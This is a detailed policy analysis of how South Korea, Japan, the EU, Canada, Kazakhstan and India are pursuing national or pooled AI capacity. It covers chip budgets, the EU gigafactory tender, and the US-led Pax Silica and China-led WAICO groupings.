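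The Korean chip budget looks too large for the stated number of processors. It comes to about $290,000 per processor, while the industry estimates in TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* imply $70,000 to $97,000 per processor for complete racks. The budget may also cover buildings, power and networking, or the government may intend to buy more chips. Parliament passed the science budget on 2 December. *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (Korea Times, 2026) gives 4.6 trillion won for processors, data and training people, with no separate figure for the frontier programme.

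President Lee Jae-myung has described the planned model as the world's highest-performing, according to World Journal's *韓砸35億元拚全球最高效主權AI模型 半導體榮景全民共享*. Ryu was more cautious in an interview published as 안's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (2026), where he called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and set the level of China's best models as the goal.

Washington's suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June does not seem to be the reason the programme funds Korean models. The ministry was already consulting companies in May, and officials justify the programme mainly by pointing to Mythos's abilities, though the suspension may have made the spending easier to defend.

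### Noetra and Japan's robots

Japan is aiming more narrowly at models for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and AIST, a national research institute, won a public tender to build these models under a programme called FRONTia, from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030. Noetra has the support of 44 companies and organisations. It intends to share the trained weights with Japanese developers, who could adapt them for factories, warehouses and hospitals.

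The choice suits Japan, a leading maker of industrial robots. Its manufacturers have machines and production data that an American chatbot company would find hard to obtain. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company would let Japanese firms keep control of their data. He also said the project might be Japan's last chance, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site.

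TechSpot reports three targets, which become less precise with time:

- a reasoning model in fiscal 2026
- a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028
- "real-world native AI", with the spatial awareness that robots need, by fiscal 2030

Japan's fiscal year ends in March, and Noetra does not plan to start building its computing infrastructure until April 2027. To meet the target date for its first model, it will therefore have to train the model on another organization's computers.

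The planned 140-megawatt data centre will hold 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors. The Japanese government has allocated 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) for the first year and may provide up to 1 trillion yen over five years, subject to annual reviews. The racks alone could cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, so spending on American hardware could roughly equal the first year's public funding. Yet one of the project's aims, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026), is to rely less on foreign technology.

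### The dependence that remains

A Korean or Japanese model protects its users if an American developer or the US government cuts off access to American models. Its developer still depends on US export licences for new chips. If Washington refused to license the next generation, the existing model would keep running, but the developer would have to train its successor on ageing machines.

This is a smaller risk for South Korea and Japan than for Malaysia or the UAE. Both were among the 18 allies that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule allowed to buy chips almost freely, and neither is among the five countries that need special licences under the November 2026 rule. Ryu says South Korea was severely short of processors in 2025, but the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says public and private purchases have grown greatly since then. There is no clear sign that American chip controls have slowed developers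 in either country.

Upstage works with FuriosaAI, one of the Korean companies that design AI chips. FuriosaAI's processors run trained models, which could reduce the number of Nvidia chips needed to serve customers. Training the models would still require Nvidia chips.

Japan's most ambitious chip project, Rapidus, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology developed with IBM. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with heavy state support, and it announced a working prototype transistor in July 2025. If it succeeds, Japan will have a domestic alternative to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

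But Rapidus manufactures chips that other companies design. Before Noetra could replace Nvidia's chips with ones made by Rapidus, someone would have to design a competitive AI processor and the software to program it. Even then, IBM's involvement could bring the chips under American export rules.

### High-bandwidth memory as a counterweight

The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs for its AI processors. This memory sits in stacks beside each processor. As a model produces an answer, its weights have to move repeatedly from memory to the processor, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. The main alternative supplier is the American company Micron.

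South Korea's memory chips are in one respect a better source of leverage than ASML's machines, which keep working after sales stop. Every new AI processor needs new memory, so a Korean embargo would reduce Nvidia's output as soon as stockpiles ran out. Micron could not quickly replace the missing supply.

If South Korea used this leverage by placing an embargo on Nvidia, it would lose revenue from the memory boom, which is paying for much of its public investment, and damage relations with its main military ally. Parliament has agreed to create a fund that channels extra tax revenue from chips into growth and regional development, as reported in The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026). The government proposed 162.3 trillion won for the fund, about 35 times the public money for the frontier programme.

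The United States could also retaliate. Korean memory factories use American equipment, and Washington already has some control over who may buy the high-bandwidth memory that South Korea would use as leverage. Since December 2024, American rules have restricted its sale to China, even when it is made in South Korea.

South Korea's memory chips are more useful for deterrence. An American president would have good reason not to cut off processor sales to the country that supplies an essential part of those processors. This gives South Korea more security than the UAE gets from hosting data centres. Japan's suppliers of chipmaking machines and materials give it some of the same protection. Neither country could use its position to demand access to a model like Mythos without unacceptable harm to itself.

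### Whether national models are worth having

The case for national models is strongest where a foreign supplier would be unacceptable. An army cannot send secret data to a computer in California. It could run a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines, but its engineers could not be sure what the model had learned in training. SK Telecom has signed a memorandum with South Korea's defence ministry on the use of AI, but this does not show that soldiers use its model.

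In 서's *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (2026), Bae expects the gap between states with and without frontier AI to grow much wider, and wants South Korea to treat a frontier model as a strategic asset. His argument resembles Leicht's for a moonshot and has the same weakness. Aiming at China's best models would leave South Korea short of the frontier even if the programme succeeded.

National projects also keep skills in the country. South Korea ranks sixth among countries losing AI professionals to the United States, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea advances in global AI race* (2026). Ryu says few Korean companies were trying to build their own models in October 2025. Several now have experience with large training runs, which they would keep even if their current models became obsolete. There are no figures yet on whether fewer researchers have left.

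Local developers cannot take an advantage in Korean for granted, because large foreign models learn enough of the language in training to compete. Upstage claims that its Solar Open 100B beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 in Korean. But in LG's own technical report, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored lower than Chinese models on expert knowledge in Korean, and LG published no Korean-language scores for the November version.

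Critics of national models say they become outdated quickly. Less than a year after the Korean project set its 95% target, Mythos had advanced the frontier so far that the ministry considered dropping the target. The head of Stanford's AI Index advises South Korea to build specialised models for its industries instead of competing with the United States and China on large general-purpose ones, according to 김's *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (2026). Japan's robot project is closer to that advice. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University sees a problem with South Korea running two programmes, because users may prefer a successful frontier model to the models from the first contest, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

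Evidence of actual use so far supports the critics. Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% adapted Chinese models, 35.9% American ones and 14.9% Korean ones, according to Lee's *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026). LG's EXAONE family accounted for 9.3%, according to Ma's *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times based on Korean reports. Bae concedes that many Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models.

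These figures probably understate the project's influence, because the four models in the August round came out too late to affect them much. They also count published adaptations, which need not be products with customers. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, so a small company would struggle to run it, let alone adapt it. SK Telecom can also reach the public through its commercial services, and Upstage through the Daum internet portal, but no public figures from either route yet show Koreans choosing these models over foreign ones.

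The original Korean project is fairly cheap insurance. For about $390 million, the country gets several teams that can train a large model and some models it can run without anyone's permission. The frontier programme is harder to justify because it would spend at least $7 billion in public and private money to match Chinese models that companies can often download for free. That would be a poor bargain if Chinese developers kept publishing their best weights, but Beijing's draft export controls and Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest flagship make this less certain.

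## The European Union and Canada: attempts to pool resources

South Korea intends to fund its frontier programme alone. Countries that shared the cost could afford more computing power, and in January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made a widely noticed case for this kind of cooperation. The European Union is attempting it through a tender for up to seven very large computing centres, but by early December it had not chosen a builder for any of them.

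### Carney's speech and what Canada has agreed since

In *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum, Carney (2026) argued that middle powers that bargain alone with a great power do so "from weakness" and compete to be the most accommodating. He thought sharing costs would be cheaper than each country trying to become self-sufficient, and he favoured a different coalition for each issue over one permanent bloc. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. He did not propose shunning the United States or China, and he mentioned a new strategic partnership with China.

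Most of the money in the deals Canada announced around the G7 summit in June went to minerals and defence. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) listed 13 partnerships and initiatives in critical minerals, which he said would lead to more than $5 billion of investment (presumably Canadian dollars). Two Japanese companies joined rare-earth projects, and South Korea, France, Germany and Italy said they intend to stockpile minerals with Canada. A Montreal company will make radios for Poland's Cyber Command under SAFE, an EU defence procurement scheme. On AI, Carney attended a roundtable with other leaders and developers and agreed to cooperate more closely with Ireland, but announced no budget for this. The mineral deals may eventually help chipmakers, but they give Canadian AI developers no computing power.

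Other cooperation on AI has also consisted of declarations. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said her country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. The group included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, so the signatories have little direct control over the laboratories that build those models.

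Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) concedes that the statement is only a call to action, but suggests it may show that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had just spoken at the institute in favour of coalitions to build and govern AI. Chatham House wants Britain, which did not sign the statement, to drive such coordination and take a leading role on AI security.

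Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use the country's G20 presidency to agree a "pact" on AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain. Even if he succeeds, common standards would not give the participants shared computers or models.

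### InvestAI and the gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, though most such totals include private investment that governments hope to attract. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train advanced models. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), the reason for building them in Europe is that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

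The tender opened on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half from the EU and half from member states, and aims to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings sees this as a smaller public commitment than in 2025.

DW (2026) converts the European total of €30 billion to $34 billion. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, about 20 times as much. The American figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, but it covers a single year, while the European money would be spread over several.

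Only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Open Future expects member states to match that amount. At their planned rate for 2026, the five American companies would spend €1 billion in about 14 hours. The rest of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have not yet agreed on.

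Companies and investors build and run the centres under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU and participating states promise to buy computing time instead of paying for construction directly. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, calls this acting as an "anchor customer". The guaranteed income should make it easier for a builder to borrow.

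El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* says that 18 member states will take part in these purchases. The tender covers two sizes of site:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to four | Up to three |
| Minimum number of AI processors | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum EU funding per site | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids, after extensions | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

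A medium site can start with 25,000 processors and expand later. Agence Europe reports that such a site would get up to €100 million of EU money in the first phase and up to €400 million in the second.

Seven sites of the minimum size would hold 600,000 processors. A budget of $34 billion comes to about $57,000 per processor, including buildings and power equipment. That is less than the $70,000 or more estimated for the racks alone in Japan's Noetra project. Bidders will therefore need cheaper chips or much more private money than the Commission's minimum.

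If the centres are built, they will be powerful enough to train large models. Half the chips at a site with 100,000 Nvidia B200s, running at 40% of their rated speed, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for a frontier model, in under four weeks. The leading American laboratories will probably be training much larger models by the time the sites open.

The processors will also be foreign, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning consortia obtain hardware. Like the Korean and Japanese projects, the gigafactories could soften the effects of another suspension of American models but would still depend on the United States for new chips.

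### Delays, demand and rivalry over sites

The Commission expected four or five proposals when it first asked for expressions of interest in AI gigafactories in 2025. It received 77, covering 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Officials had hoped to select the winners by the end of 2025, but the tender only opened in July 2026. EuroHPC later moved its deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived. This is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

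Two more extensions followed. In early November EuroHPC gave bidders for medium sites until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of the month it gave bidders for large sites until 30 December. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the November delay "very regrettable", but said that member states had asked for time to arrange financing and contracts.

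She hoped projects could begin within a year. Each centre should open within 18 months of its contract, so one contracted in November 2027 might not open until spring 2029. Brookings, writing before these delays, expected the first centres to open around mid-2028.

Some bidders doubt that the centres will make money. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews with unnamed participants, reports that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender reportedly requires an equal split between training and running models, but the bidders estimate that current demand is about 30% for training and 70% for running. They also complain that public funding covers only the chips, not buildings, network connections, staff or electricity.

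Deutsche Telekom's experience suggests that the problem is not a general lack of demand. Its AI centre in Munich, whose main users include Siemens and Daimler Truck, opened in February 2026 and sold out within months, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. The company is expanding the centre from 12 to 20 megawatts and would invest €1 billion in a jointly funded gigafactory of more than 100 megawatts. But it has not committed to a bid, because it is unsure the project would be financially viable. A 100-megawatt site that has to use half its capacity for training is much harder to fill than a 12-megawatt site serving industrial customers.

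Competition between countries makes it harder to pool money. According to EuroHPC JU, a government's financial commitment supports a gigafactory on its own territory. Finance ministries are therefore mostly backing national bids, even though the purchasing is joint. Brookings also describes countries competing over who hosts the computers, whose company leads and who gets the jobs.

Some bidders are trying to work across borders. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain. Telia, Nokia and three partners want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Spreading the centre out would let the group use spare electricity in several countries and rely less on any one site. It would also make the largest training runs harder, as would the UAE's plan to disperse its campus.

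### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU could have more influence as a customer than as an investor. Its public authorities buy about €2 trillion of services, works and supplies a year, or 13.6% of the bloc's economic output. The public money in the gigafactory tender equals 0.5% of one year's purchases and is spread over several years.

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would introduce non-price criteria for public bodies buying cloud and AI systems. If these criteria carried enough weight, a European supplier could win a contract over an American company that had made a cheaper offer.

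Brookings calls the act a small step in the right direction and doubts that the draft would necessarily change what public bodies buy. The act was still a proposal in September. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can bind any buyer, and they could strengthen or weaken the criteria.

### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company that has released many of its models with open weights, is the EU's main developer of general-purpose AI. Brookings reports that it is expanding into running models for customers on computers in Europe, hosting other developers' models and selling computing capacity. This may be sensible, because customers have little reason to pay for a slightly weaker European model when they can download a good Chinese one for free, but they may pay a European company to run either.

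The expansion has also made Mistral more dependent on American companies. It uses Nvidia's hardware, and Microsoft provides financing and customers. A French hospital that chose Mistral would have a supplier subject to European law, but the US government could still affect Mistral's access to new chips.

Mistral's models are well behind the best. In August 2026, every Mistral model on Artificial Analysis's index ranked below Motif 3, the model that South Korea eliminated from its national contest that month.

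Gigafactories could ease Europe's shortage of large data centres, but Mistral would still have to pay for the computing time and find data and researchers. Brookings sees the company's small size as a reason not to leave the task to separate national champions.

### Two plans for joint action

ECFR proposed its "capability club" in February 2026. The EU would start it and invite other middle powers to join. Members would fund research into new approaches to AI, share computing centres and offer the results to poorer countries as an alternative to American and Chinese products. The research could follow the example of the Frontier AI Initiative, which France and Germany announced in November 2025. That initiative seeks public and private funding and has the support of 30 leading researchers.

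The plan relies partly on a prediction that present AI methods will reach their limits. If they do, a club that had invested early in another approach, such as AI for robots, could catch up without spending as much as the leaders have. ECFR thinks the research could lower costs even if the prediction is wrong. But it expects any new method to improve with more computing power, so the members would still need large data centres.

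ECFR wants the EU to give other members access to its gigafactories. In return, those members would make a contribution and give access to their own facilities, such as Britain's AI Research Resource or the centres planned under Canada's computing strategy. The exchange is fair in principle, but the EU has no gigafactories yet.

Brookings proposes a more detailed plan, in which countries would share the parts of AI development that are expensive to duplicate, including major training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications and how they are used. The plan concentrates on critical services such as power grids and hospitals, where Brookings sees the best opportunity for middle powers.

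The most useful part of the plan is binding public purchasing, in which governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for a fixed period. A company with such a contract could borrow against the future income and build the product before a wider market existed. Its first customers would also generate operating data that could improve the product. Japanese and South Korean suppliers could compete for European contracts, and vice versa.

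Committing 1% of the EU's €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to European AI would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. This figure is optimistic, because much of that purchasing does not involve AI. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, though governments can invoke security exceptions.

Purchasing would not cover all the upfront costs. Brookings estimates that the programme needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. It suggests a joint European bond. The EU would need unanimous agreement on a budget to support the bond. That agreement will be harder to reach because the EU begins repaying its pandemic-era borrowing in 2028.

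### Airbus or Gaia-X

Brookings tests its plan against two earlier European projects. Airbus had capital, binding orders from its first customers and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, which aimed to create a European network of data and cloud services, had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product. After years of standards work and pilot projects, it had produced no competitor to the American cloud companies.

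| Project | Who delivers | Capital | Committed customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | One company | Its own balance sheet | Binding launch orders |
| Gaia-X | Nobody in particular | Little | None |
| EU gigafactories | One consortium per site | Mostly private, still to be raised | EU and 18 states, with firm budgets only for the first phase |
| ECFR's club | Not specified | Contributions from members | None |
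| Brookings' coalition | Left open | Several hundred billion dollars needed | Binding public purchasing |

Despite their delays, the gigafactories resemble Airbus in that each will have an owner and a public customer. Their main weakness is that the larger second phase depends on an unapproved budget. ECFR's club looks more like Gaia-X. To avoid the same outcome, Brookings proposes starting small, with a few governments and companies funding one project around Noetra, Japan's developer of AI for robots. Countries would gain rights to shared technology in proportion to their contributions, and major spending would require a supermajority, so no single member could block it.

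The comparison with Airbus has a limit that Brookings does not discuss. An airline can use an aircraft for decades, but a language model may be outdated within a year, so a ministry bound by a long contract could be stuck with a worse model than others use. This risk is smaller for software that controls a railway or power grid, where reliability matters more than having the latest model, and this supports Brookings' choice of market.

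### Retaliation, adoption and access

Brookings expects the United States to react even to a carefully presented coalition. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, pressure military allies or impose tariffs on semiconductors. It could also object that a separate coalition conflicts with Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that the EU joined in June.

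Washington seems unlikely to target the gigafactories, because they would buy hundreds of thousands of American processors. Binding purchasing rules are more likely to provoke it, since they would take government contracts away from American cloud companies. Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, buying from several suppliers and making software easy to move between them. These measures would give Europe time in a dispute, but it has no substitute for Nvidia's best processors.

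Another objection is that countries like Britain and Canada should focus their effort on using AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that a model nearly as good as the best is enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, and that the gains come from fitting it into that work on a large scale. It argues that middle powers can win this contest by collaborating. This is a strong argument against paying for a European copy of a model that companies can already download. It is weaker for cyber defence, where having the best model matters more, and it assumes that someone will keep supplying good models.

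Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers have paid enough attention to that assumption. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, argued in July 2025 that all their strategies require access to chips and models that the United States and China control, yet they rarely study what the two leaders intend to do with that control. He considered three possibilities:

- If both leaders restrict AI for security reasons, a middle power needs a patron. It has to be useful enough that the patron would suffer from cutting it off, and secure enough to be trusted with the technology.
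- If both treat AI mainly as an export, a middle power needs enough income to buy it and can bargain with both.
- If the United States restricts its models while China sells cheaply, a middle power must choose between costly access to the best systems and easier access to weaker ones.

The value of Europe's gigafactories differs across these cases. If both leaders sell freely, a European company can rent computing power and models from the cheapest supplier, and the public money mainly provides protection in case access is later cut off. If Washington restricts chips as well as models, the centres' operators cannot replace their processors. The centres are most useful when the United States sells chips to Europe but withholds its best models, as it did for almost three weeks in June 2026. Even then, a European developer would need a good model ready to run on them.

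## Kazakhstan: joining both the American and the Chinese AI groupings

Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people that makes little of the technology it needs, has joined both an American-led and a Chinese-led AI grouping, whereas the European Union and Canada hope to depend less on both powers. On 25 June 2026 it signed up to Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China leads. American officials have since objected to Kazakhstan belonging to both.

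### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The State Department launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure minerals, chips, energy and AI models for its members while reducing their reliance on China. Its members before the summer of 2026 included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Nine more parties joined at a summit in Washington that June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* lists what appear to be the same nine: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union.

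Italy followed in July. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counted 25 signatories in October, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Taiwan probably accounts for the difference, if it takes part without having signed.

The framework is non-binding, so members take on few duties, and Washington could presumably drop a country from meetings and projects without any formal procedure. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, Washington wants to draw partners into joint projects and export controls. In return, members get access to shared investments in AI projects. The United States also plans a network of "Foundry Schools" with Stanford University to train engineers in member countries. Bean defends the initiative but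 reports complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

At the same summit, 35 governments, including Kazakhstan's, signed a broader document, the AI Opportunity Statement. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, sets out three priorities: regulation that favours innovation; cooperation on energy, minerals and chips; and private investment in data centres and models. The signatories "aim", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor" to do these things, so the wording commits them to no particular action. They also agree to explore jointly exporting "our AI stack", the whole set of technologies from chips to applications.

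The statement has no budget or deadline, and it does not mention China or membership of other groupings. But it repeatedly uses the word "trusted" without defining it, so Washington can decide later which partners and models qualify.

### China's organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, warning of an AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* lists training, research partnerships and the sharing of open models among the promised benefits. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

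The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan joined, as did Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. This brought the total to at least 34.

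WAICO is a more formal body than Pax Silica. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The ministry's summary sets out broad aims, such as safe and fair development of AI, but no financial contributions, specific duties or grounds for expelling a member. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) says its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. If members adopt standards that Chinese products already meet, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them.

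| | Pax Silica | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 25 in October 2026 | 35 | 29 founders; at least 34 by the end of July 2026 |
| Form | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statement of shared aims | Agreement creating an international organisation |
| Main benefits | Shared investments, training for engineers | Promises to cooperate | A say in standards, training, open models |
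| Exclusivity | Washington says members cannot seriously support a rival | None in the text | None in China's official summary |

China can also offer its partners money. The research lab AidData, cited in an Associated Press story carried by Business Standard, found Chinese official grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. As far as anyone has reported, this funding does not depend on WAICO membership. The most specific advantage of membership so far is the easier terms Beijing has promised under its draft controls on AI exports.

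Reuters and RUSI identify Kazakhstan as the only country in both the American grouping, Pax Silica, and the Chinese one, WAICO. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar, a Pax Silica member, among WAICO's founders. This is probably a mistake, since RUSI still described Kazakhstan as the only country in both three months later.

### What Kazakhstan offers and receives

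Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev wants AI to become another export industry. The country has large reserves of critical minerals and lies on the Trans-Caspian trade route between Europe and Asia. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, wants it to expand into mineral processing, data centres and high-tech manufacturing rather than only sell raw materials, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Казахстан присоединяется к инициативе Pax Silica для развития AI-инфраструктуры*.

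These plans rely most on American technology. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are adapted from Meta's open-weight models. Google has agreed to run part of its cloud network from Astana, the capital.

RUSI says that China supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI system. Kazakhstan has also proposed a "Digital Bridge" with China for research, technology transfer and digital trade. It is dealing with both sides in satellite internet. Amazon and a Shanghai company both expect to enter the Kazakh market in 2027, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan seeks higher oil output capacity estimate*.

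The largest project is Data Center Valley, a group of data centres beside the coal power stations of Ekibastuz. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telephone company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The plan is for 100,000 processors, including GB300s and Vera Rubins, at a cost of up to $10 billion.

That comes to $100,000 per processor, slightly more than the top estimate for Vera Rubin racks alone in Japan's Noetra project. The budget leaves little for buildings and power equipment unless many of the processors are cheaper GB300s.

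The $10 billion is planned spending, and there is no public figure for how much has been spent. Kazakhtelecom and its partners signed an initial agreement for one data centre on 2 October, and construction is under way. RUSI reported plans for 186 megawatts in 2027. By 30 November, *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (Kemelova, 2026) gave a figure of 304 megawatts across three data centres, out of an eventual gigawatt. At the power per processor planned for Noetra, 100,000 processors would need about 500 megawatts, so even 304 megawatts may not be enough for all of them.

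Kazakh officials say that Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. This investment is easier to verify because the money has been received, but the total covers every industry, which makes it harder to connect with AI.

Electricity is a weaker attraction than officials suggest. Kazakhstan used 124.6 terawatt-hours in 2025 and generated 123.1, so it was already short. A gigawatt of data centres running all year would add about 7% to current use. The national grid operator expects a surplus of 2.8 gigawatts in 2029 even with the data centres. But the energy ministry's plan requires 13 gigawatts of new capacity by then, and peak demand in 2025 was 17.7 gigawatts. In October Tokayev said that output was clearly not enough for the country's plans. Coal plants, which are more than 50 years old on average, supply 62% of the electricity.

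American chip rules also limit what Kazakhstan can gain from belonging to both groupings. China is an obvious market for computing power from Ekibastuz, but the November rule's limit on using American chips to serve Chinese companies applies there as well.

### Washington's demand for a choice

In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment and was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." They did not name China in the draft, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Countries that also joined Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American-led coalition.

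Some of the intended recipients had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, which contains no such condition. For them the letter would have been mainly a warning to stay out of WAICO if they wanted closer ties with Washington.

The State Department took a similar position publicly in October, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. A country that signs WAICO's agreement and then does little may not count as "substantively engaging". Kazakhstan would have trouble making that case, because it has offered to host the organisation's first meeting and its regional office for Central Asia.

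By early December there was no public report that the State Department had sent the letter, or that any country had left either grouping under pressure. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both on 22 October, and no withdrawal has been reported since. The government has continued to seek investment and build. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov inspected Data Center Valley on 6 November. A day earlier, Londian Wason (2026), a copper-foil maker listed in New York, agreed to build a plant in Kazakhstan with a partner for about $810 million. The plant would make foil for batteries and for circuit boards in AI servers, but production will not begin until 2029.

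Kazakhstan was not among the countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with the United States on 15 November. This might be a penalty for joining WAICO, but Argentina, Chile and Greece did not sign either, so Kazakhstan's absence is weak evidence of a penalty.

The United States could put pressure on Kazakhstan without expelling it from the American grouping. Kazakhstan's first national supercomputer was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Delaying chips for Data Center Valley would hurt Kazakhstan far more than excluding it from summits, and American officials could delay them without giving WAICO as the reason.

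### India's looser form of hedging

India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, at the international AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that the two countries would "build together, not just buy from one another", according to Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. India has not joined WAICO. It keeps some ties with China through BRICS, and Indian companies use DeepSeek and Qwen. But its border dispute with China gives India its own reasons to avoid a Chinese-led organisation.

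India is also building its own AI capacity. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). The programme gives start-ups and researchers subsidised time on AI processors, and in 2025 it chose Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model. The processors are still largely foreign, so the subsidy makes computing cheaper but doesn't end India's dependence on American chips.

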